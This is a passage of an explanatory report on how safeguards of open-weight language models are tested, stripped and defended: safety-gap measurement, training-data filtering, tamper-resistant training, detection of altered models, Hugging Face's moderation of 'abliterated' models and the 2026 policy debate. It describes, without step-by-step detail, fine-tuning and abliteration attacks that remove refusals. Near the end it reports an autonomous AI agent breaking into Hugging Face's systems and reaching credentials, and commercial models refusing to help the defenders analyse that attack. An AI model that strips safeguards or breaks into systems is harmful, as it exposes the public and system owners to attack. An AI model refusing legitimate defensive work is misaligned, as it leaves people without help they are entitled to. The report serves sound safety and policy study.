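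OpenAI asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question its authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent. The reviewers could improve the test, but OpenAI still decided whether to release its own model. OpenAI gave outsiders much more to examine than Meta had in 2023, when Meta said only that its weapons tests of Llama 2 had found marginal problems.

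### Measuring the safety gap

Few developers can afford a test like OpenAI's. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI published a free toolkit for a simpler one. It measures what they call the safety gap, the difference between how much dangerous help a model gives as released and how much it gives after someone removes its safeguards.

One estimate of how much dangerous help a model gives multiplies two numbers. The first is the model's compliance rate on 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The second is its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but cover knowledge related to the dangerous kind. A model that knows a lot but always refuses scores zero. One that complies with 95% of the requests and gets 85% of the questions right scores about 0.81.

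Researchers tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, both with their safeguards and with them removed. Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

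The gap therefore grew with model size. Most of the original models scored below 0.05, so a developer who tested only those might think the largest was about as safe as the smallest. Refusals hid the larger models' greater knowledge. Llama 3.3 was an exception, complying with far more of these requests than the other Llamas even before anyone altered it. The Financial Times later unlocked it in under ten minutes.

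The score is only a rough guide to danger. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP, which would make the toolkit overstate the risk. They studied only two model families, Llama and Qwen, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist alteration.

The researchers found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models in this way. Meta said it had evaluated Llama for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but didn't publish the methods or results. Alibaba reported a short safety test of Qwen 2.5 with its refusals intact, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

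### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned something, removing its refusals won't reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and amount of training, but the researchers removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training text of some of them.

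The researchers first used a simple program to search the documents for words from a list, such as "pathogen". Most documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look, and the rest were treated as suspicious. In one version, a small language model then checked some of the suspicious documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every suspicious document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

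Before testing the models on WMDP's biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues found that anyone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right without knowing any biology. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The flaw also makes the 55% scored by the smallest Llama in FAR.AI's study less impressive.

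The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Safeguards added to finished models had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

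The 10,000-step attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and somebody who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material to train on than running more steps. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce even though they are fairly harmless, and documents with dangerous details would probably be harder to get. Nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

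A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The filtered models could answer biology questions well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. The researchers note that a person who can find the passage can also read it without a model's help, so this may not add much danger. It could matter more for a novice who finds the right scientific paper but can't understand it.

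The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would be a better safeguard than ignorance. They had another language model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and added the results to the training text. It didn't work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

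The experiment used small models that had no chat training and were not competitive with others of their size. It tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions rather than the long practical work of making a weapon. The results are good evidence that filtering can keep knowledge of a narrow scientific subject out of a model, but not yet that it would do so in a leading model.

OpenAI had less success when it filtered some hazardous biology out of the training text for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same data removed. But gpt-oss did about as well, and they concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

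The two results don't necessarily conflict. Halving a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything relevant. They also compared models that differed mainly in the filtering, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. OpenAI's result suggests that developers have to filter thoroughly to keep a model from learning a subject.

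Thorough filtering of training data hurts developers more in some subjects than in others. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues give the example of programming, which is useful to both businesses and hackers. A developer that removed it would lose many customers. They also note that training datasets are so large that developers can't easily be sure a filter has found everything.

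Filtering protects even less against harms that require no rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones. They think this is because a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from almost anywhere in its training data. If someone unlocked a filtered model, it would probably still write phishing emails or abusive stories like those the altered Gemma 3 produced for the Financial Times.

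Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different objection, telling the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it for malicious purposes. He said it was "not clear at all" that leaving out harmful data makes a model well behaved.

There is some evidence for this. The researchers who filtered out toxic text found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick with prompts than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model may need to learn about bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general behaviour and not to specialised facts. But they didn't train their models to refuse, so their experiment doesn't show whether a chat model that lacks those facts would fail to recognise a suspicious biology question.

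The objection matters most for the unaltered chat model. Once somebody has removed the model's refusals, its ability to recognise malice no longer protects anyone, but its lack of knowledge about the subject might. A company that runs the model as a product could also use a separate filter, with knowledge of the subject, to recognise malicious requests.

### Training meant to resist alteration

Other researchers have tried to protect models that already have the dangerous knowledge. In August 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the model's weights so that the attacks would fail. If the protection had lasted, a developer could have published a model that people could adapt for ordinary purposes but not for dangerous ones.

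TAR did poorly in later tests. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a December 2024 study in which small changes to the attacker's training were enough to defeat supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues report that two groups found TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model write less fluently and weakened unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because they considered it too expensive and delicate.

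Some researchers have also tried to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that others have reversed this by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that may explain why. It found that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over them. More fine-tuning can then remove the wrapper.

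O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these methods, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects. Before any attack, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But its protection quickly failed when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text that was not about dangerous biology, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

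Circuit breaking still helped when combined with filtering. It made it harder for a model to use a dangerous passage that someone supplied, which filtering alone could not prevent. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the passage.

### Detecting altered models

A business that downloads a model may want to know whether somebody has removed its refusals. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), Glen Messenger of Google Cloud describes a tool that checks for this by examining the model's internal activity. Testing the model with harmful questions takes time, and a dishonest supplier could train a model to refuse the usual test questions but answer others.

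His tool gives the model pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive and how to build a birdhouse. In a model with intact safety training, the two requests usually produce clearly different internal activity. If the difference is small, the tool raises a warning. The check takes 10 to 40 seconds. If the business has the original model, the tool can also check for changes from it.

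Messenger tried it on 14 models, half of them ordinary chat models and the rest base models or unlocked variants. The first check classified ten correctly (71%). That is better than the seven a tool would get right by approving every model, but 14 models is a small sample. The size of the internal difference was only moderately related to how often a model complied with harmful requests.

The tool's mistakes show that unlocking does not always leave the same traces. It flagged two Dolphin models and an abliterated Llama. An abliterated Gemma 2 passed the first check, and Messenger could detect it only by comparing it with the original. DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama, passed both checks. Its internal activity looked much like the original's, yet it complied with 97% of harmful requests by his measure. He calls this the main limitation of his approach.

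The tool also flagged an unaltered chat model, a later version of Mistral 7B. The model complied with 95% of the harmful requests, so a business would probably welcome the warning. But a warning doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with a model, because the developer may never have trained it to refuse much.

Detection helps people who want the original model but have received a different one. It doesn't stop people from deliberately choosing an unlocked variant, and most makers of these variants openly say what they have changed.

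### Deciding whether to publish the weights

Of these measures, only keeping the weights private prevents outsiders from altering a model, and it fails if the weights leak. It also takes away the benefits of publishing them, so developers have tried to define when a model would be too dangerous to release.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework sorted risks into three levels, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*. Meta would stop developing a model if the risk was "critical", not release it in its current state if the risk was "high", and think further about how to release it if the risk was "moderate".

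Meta later replaced this with a broader set of rules, which it says apply whether it publishes a model's weights, offers limited access through its servers or keeps the model closed. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI systems. Loss of control was a new addition, and Meta says it now tests how models behave when they have more autonomy. The rule on "catastrophic" risks that a person close to Meta described to the Financial Times comes from this framework.

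That rule allows a release if Meta can sufficiently reduce the danger. For an open-weight model, that depends on whether the safeguards would survive users modifying the model. Refusals usually don't, and users can leave out a separate filter. Thorough filtering of the training text might count, at least for biology. If Meta relied on refusals to bring a dangerous model below the threshold, the rule would offer little protection once people had downloaded the model.

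Developers have delayed or withdrawn weights, often because they were uncertain about a model or hadn't finished testing it, as with GPT-2, one size of Llama 2 and WizardLM-2. None of these developers had shown that their model was too dangerous to publish.

Researchers also withhold some material related to the models they release. OpenAI did not publish the versions of gpt-oss that it had trained to be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues published their models trained on filtered data but, as a precaution, not the documents they had filtered out. Publishing those documents could have saved an attacker some of the work of collecting them.

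OpenAI could justify releasing gpt-oss because even altered versions stayed below the High capability level. Wallace and colleagues think that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach that level. They write that safe releases will then probably require more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats, as well as new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. One of their examples is TAR, which other researchers had already broken.

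## What have hosting sites and governments done?

No developer has found a safeguard that lasts, so hosting sites have much influence over how easily people can find an unlocked model. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model advertised for cyberattacks but left up others with similar advertising. The debate in Washington that summer was about the broader question of whether to restrict open-weight models altogether.

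### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", along with content meant to spread or generate malicious code. The wording comes from *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, an entry in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for such purposes. A programming model may well write malware when asked, whether or not its refusals have been removed.

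The policy also bans terrorist content, hate speech, harassment, sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. These rules are harder to apply to a language model than to a picture or a dataset, because a model can produce all of this content without containing any of it in a form that a moderator could inspect.

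Hugging Face says in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that its rules give special weight to consent, including people's consent to how others represent them. A consent rule works well for a tool that makes fake pictures of a particular actress, because she can say whether she agreed, but a text model that answers every question has no identifiable victim until somebody misuses it.

Another clause comes closer to covering unlocking. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, people must take appropriate steps before uploading a model to reduce the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Someone who removes a model's refusals and adds no other protection has done roughly the opposite. But ConductAtlas labels the clause as a duty on Australian users, and thousands of unlocked models remain on the site, so Hugging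 Face evidently doesn't treat it as a general ban.

The company could become stricter without rewriting its policy, because another clause lets it moderate further kinds of content as machine learning changes. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets out no criteria or process. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026.

Developers who object to an altered copy of their model can also file an intellectual property complaint with Hugging Face. If the uploader formally contests the complaint, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action. Meta could try this against unlocked versions of Llama, since it treats the weights as proprietary. Mistral and Z.ai would find it much harder to object to altered copies of Mistral 7B and GLM-5.3, because those models' licences allow reuse.

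### The October removal

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. In early October the site removed an altered GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". The user who had uploaded it still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. The remaining GLM-5.3 refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the user's own tests.

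The same person or group made both GLM-5.3 copies from the same original model, so they could probably do much the same things. One visible difference was how they were advertised. The surviving copy also requires people to accept conditions before downloading it, a form of the gating that Hugging Face hurriedly introduced for GPT-4chan in 2022.

Advertising doesn't fully explain the decision either. Stokel-Walker found other models still on the site whose makers promoted them for offensive security. One model's creators claimed it had written working ransomware and software that secretly records keystrokes in their tests, which seems to violate a ban on generating malicious code. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

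Complaints may be part of the explanation. Hugging Face's help page *Moderation* says anyone can report a model for an ethical, legal or other problem, which opens a public discussion. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and can't examine each one by hand, so it may look closely at a reported model and never notice a nearly identical one. This is a guess, because the company hasn't given its reasons.

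Hugging Face says it generally weighs competing concerns in each context, with discussion inside the company and among its users. This allows sensible judgement about a security tool or a novelist's writing assistant. But without reasons for individual decisions, people who publish unlocked models can't tell what is allowed, and outsiders can't tell whether Hugging Face treats similar models alike.

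Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual images made without consent, but the European nonprofit AI Forensics found "virtually no safeguards" against tools that produce them, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The researchers gave nine of the site's most popular image-editing apps an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version, and seven produced one. These apps run on Hugging Face's cloud service, where the company could filter requests and results. It can't do this for models that people download and run themselves.

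Specialists disagree about what Hugging Face should do with unlocked models. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the internal pattern that abliteration suppresses, said he felt "a bit torn".

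### Nvidia's purchase

The October removal came a month after the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. This addresses competitors' concerns about losing their place on the site, but leaves unclear whether a hobbyist's altered copy has the same protection as the developer's original.

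Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it (Lilly, *It's Official*, 2026). The Indian Express expected antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe to scrutinize the deal (*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). Nothing published so far shows that Nvidia had any part in the October removal.

The purchase still matters to people who make unlocked models because so many of them depend on Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called the "concentration of power" the biggest risk in AI and, according to Lilly, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Weidmann has been preparing for stricter rules at Hugging Face since at least May, when he told NPR he was working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites began taking down abliterated models.

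### Ollama and GitHub

Ollama supplies some unlocked models directly, including Hartford's Dolphin. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications built around unlocked models mentioned Ollama in their introductory notes, while 14% pointed to direct downloads from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted Dolphin, developers could still install it from Ollama. The survey doesn't cover whether Ollama has ever removed an unlocked model.

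GitHub mostly hosts code rather than models, but it has explained more fully how it judges AI tools. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists what the company considers when a tool might produce terrorist content or sexual images of people without their consent: how the developer has configured and marketed the project, what the documentation contains, which sites it links to and what kind of support its maintainers offer. If Hugging Face used a similar test, a model's advertising would count against it even if its weights were no more dangerous than another model's.

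GitHub prefers temporary restrictions on code that could serve both attackers and defenders. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* states that these restrictions are not meant to remove the code permanently, and that owners can appeal. This fits the company's defence of hosting code like Heretic. A temporary restriction would be odd for an unlocked model, though, because no later software update will end the danger.

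### What does removal achieve?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that restrictions by hosting sites hinder casual users but not determined ones. The Hugging Face account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of unlocked models, 11% of all those in the 10a Labs survey and the second most of any account. Some time after 10a Labs collected its data, the account and all its models disappeared from the site, which gives some support to the report's conclusion about determined users.

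10a Labs doesn't say why the Triangle104 account, a major supplier, disappeared. Hugging Face may have removed it, or the owner may have closed it, so the case can't be counted as a moderation decision. According to 10a Labs, copies of the models Triangle104 had distributed were still available elsewhere. The account had compressed other people's models, so its disappearance didn't delete the originals. The largest repackager also takes public requests, so a user who couldn't find a particular copy could ask for a new one.

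But 10a Labs didn't publish a list of surviving models or compare downloads before and after the account disappeared. Some people may have followed a dead link, given up and gone back to an ordinary chatbot. The case is therefore good evidence that removing one account leaves most of the supply in place, but it doesn't show how many casual users the removal puts off.

10a Labs also argues that the repackagers are the main bottleneck in the supply, because a few accounts, including Triangle104, made most of the compressed copies. Action against them would affect more of the existing copies than action against the same number of people who alter models. The effect might not last, because compressing a model takes less skill than altering one and other volunteers could take over the work.

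Users also got around a ban on some image models. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing such models, decided to ban those that imitate real people. It gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and reposted them on Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The notice gave users time to save the models, but GPT-4chan's users had also kept copies, even though Hugging Face blocked that model within days.

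Removing a model can still be worthwhile even if copies survive. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could strip out refusals themselves, but he sees a difference between that and a site offering the modified model to everyone. Someone who has to learn about Heretic and run it correctly may lose interest, especially if they only wanted to try something unpleasant on a whim. But Heretic has lowered this barrier, at least for models that fit on a home computer.

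For the largest models, removal might hinder more people, because few have the hardware to make a replacement. But the people who can run such a model tend to be better equipped and more determined, and others can pay a company like Abliteration.ai for access. Hugging Face doesn't control what that company runs on its own servers.

### What governments have done

In April 2026, NCITE, a research group supported by the Department of Homeland Security, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee then published a video in which Andy Ogles warned, as NPR reports, that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction".

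A demonstration can show lawmakers how readily a model answers, which is useful if they assumed refusals were permanent, but it can't show that the answers would work. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss almost never refused, yet it stayed below the company's High level for biology. Ogles had good reason to be alarmed by how available these models were, but the claim about weapons needs stronger evidence than the fact that a model will discuss them.

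Some governments have acted against particular uses. The European Union and Britain have taken steps to ban apps that "nudify" people in photographs, according to Engadget. Such a law is easier to draft than one against unlocked models, because a nudifying app has one obvious purpose and an identifiable victim, while an unlocked language model might help both novelists and fraudsters.

If ConductAtlas is right that the duty in Hugging Face's policy to reduce risks before uploading is for Australian users, Australia has influenced that policy. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, writes in *Hugging Face* that the company says it removes models that break its rules, but that people have reportedly uploaded models that can generate harmful material. The page is mainly a guide for users and links to the company's form for reporting content.

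### The 2026 dispute over open weights

An attack on Hugging Face intensified the American debate. In July 2026, the company found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports.

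TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2* noted that the US government was considering a ban on open-weight AI when a Chinese open-weight model helped Hugging Face contain an attack by an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Over-refusal did hurt a defender in this emergency, but the incident supports publishing weights more than removing refusals, because Hugging Face got the help it needed from Z.ai's own release. CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2 for its willingness to help develop cyberattacks, and a similar willingness to handle attackers' code may have made it useful here.

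A company could also solve this problem without publishing weights, by giving trusted security teams a version of a closed model that refuses less. But the provider would decide which teams to trust, and they would need its approval before an attack began, whereas Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission to use an open-weight model.

Later that month, Huang joined the social network X and, in his first post, shared an open letter he had helped write on the importance of open weights. The signatories included Dell, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Perplexity, according to Lilly. In the post, Huang argued that open weights give more people access to AI and keep a few companies from controlling it. He also claimed that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity.

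Several signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, and Perplexity had sold access to an altered DeepSeek-R1. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and startups and universities do benefit from models they can't afford to train. But these benefits aren't evidence of how much harm unlocked copies do, and some supporters of open weights dislike what people do with them. Two months before the letter, the Heretic project had withdrawn its altered Llama models after Meta sent it a legal notice.

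Anthropic published some evidence for the other side in September. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. After the researchers removed the model's safeguards, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Anthropic's closed models compete with open-weight ones, so the company too has an interest in the outcome. Its browser test is still more informative about danger than a count of refusals, because an attack on a browser either works or fails.

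Chinese models make an American ban on publishing weights less likely to achieve much, because people could still download Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, which already supply about half of new unlocked variants. The government could also try to restrict the use of Chinese models, but like Hugging Face, it would have trouble with copies that people already hold. The Indian Express describes Silicon Valley as increasingly divided over how to respond to new Chinese models, and supporters of Nvidia's purchase hope it will strengthen American alternatives.

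### How far open models trail closed ones

All of these arguments depend partly on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. NPR cites the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate of less than a year, and the Singapore Consensus put the gap at only several months. Researchers interviewed for CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* thought China's embrace of open weights was helping it catch up with the United States.

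The lag between closed and open-weight models matters for cybersecurity. NPR reports that closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have become good at finding software flaws and have begun to write code that exploits them. Companies can use such a model to find and fix their own flaws before attackers have anything as good. They have about ten months to do this if open-weight models are ten months behind, but many won't finish in time if the lag is only two months.

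Even a long delay protects only those who use it to update their software. GLM-5.3's successful attacks exploited known flaws, for which a fix usually exists or is in development. A business that updates its browsers promptly is at little risk from these attacks, but a hospital running old software may remain exposed for years.

The delay also gives governments a warning, because they can test a closed model and expect an open-weight model to have the same abilities within months. Someone will probably then remove that model's safeguards, so governments can judge the future risk better from what the closed model does when it answers freely than from how often it refuses.

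A shorter gap makes open models more valuable as well as more dangerous. A university or small security team gains more from a model that is two months behind the best than from one that is two years behind, and would lose more from a ban. A single figure for the gap also hides differences between fields, since a model may be close to the best at programming and much further behind in biology. A delay gives less protection in biology than in software, because developers can release a software fix overnight, while better vaccines or tighter checks on laboratory supplies can take years to arrange.
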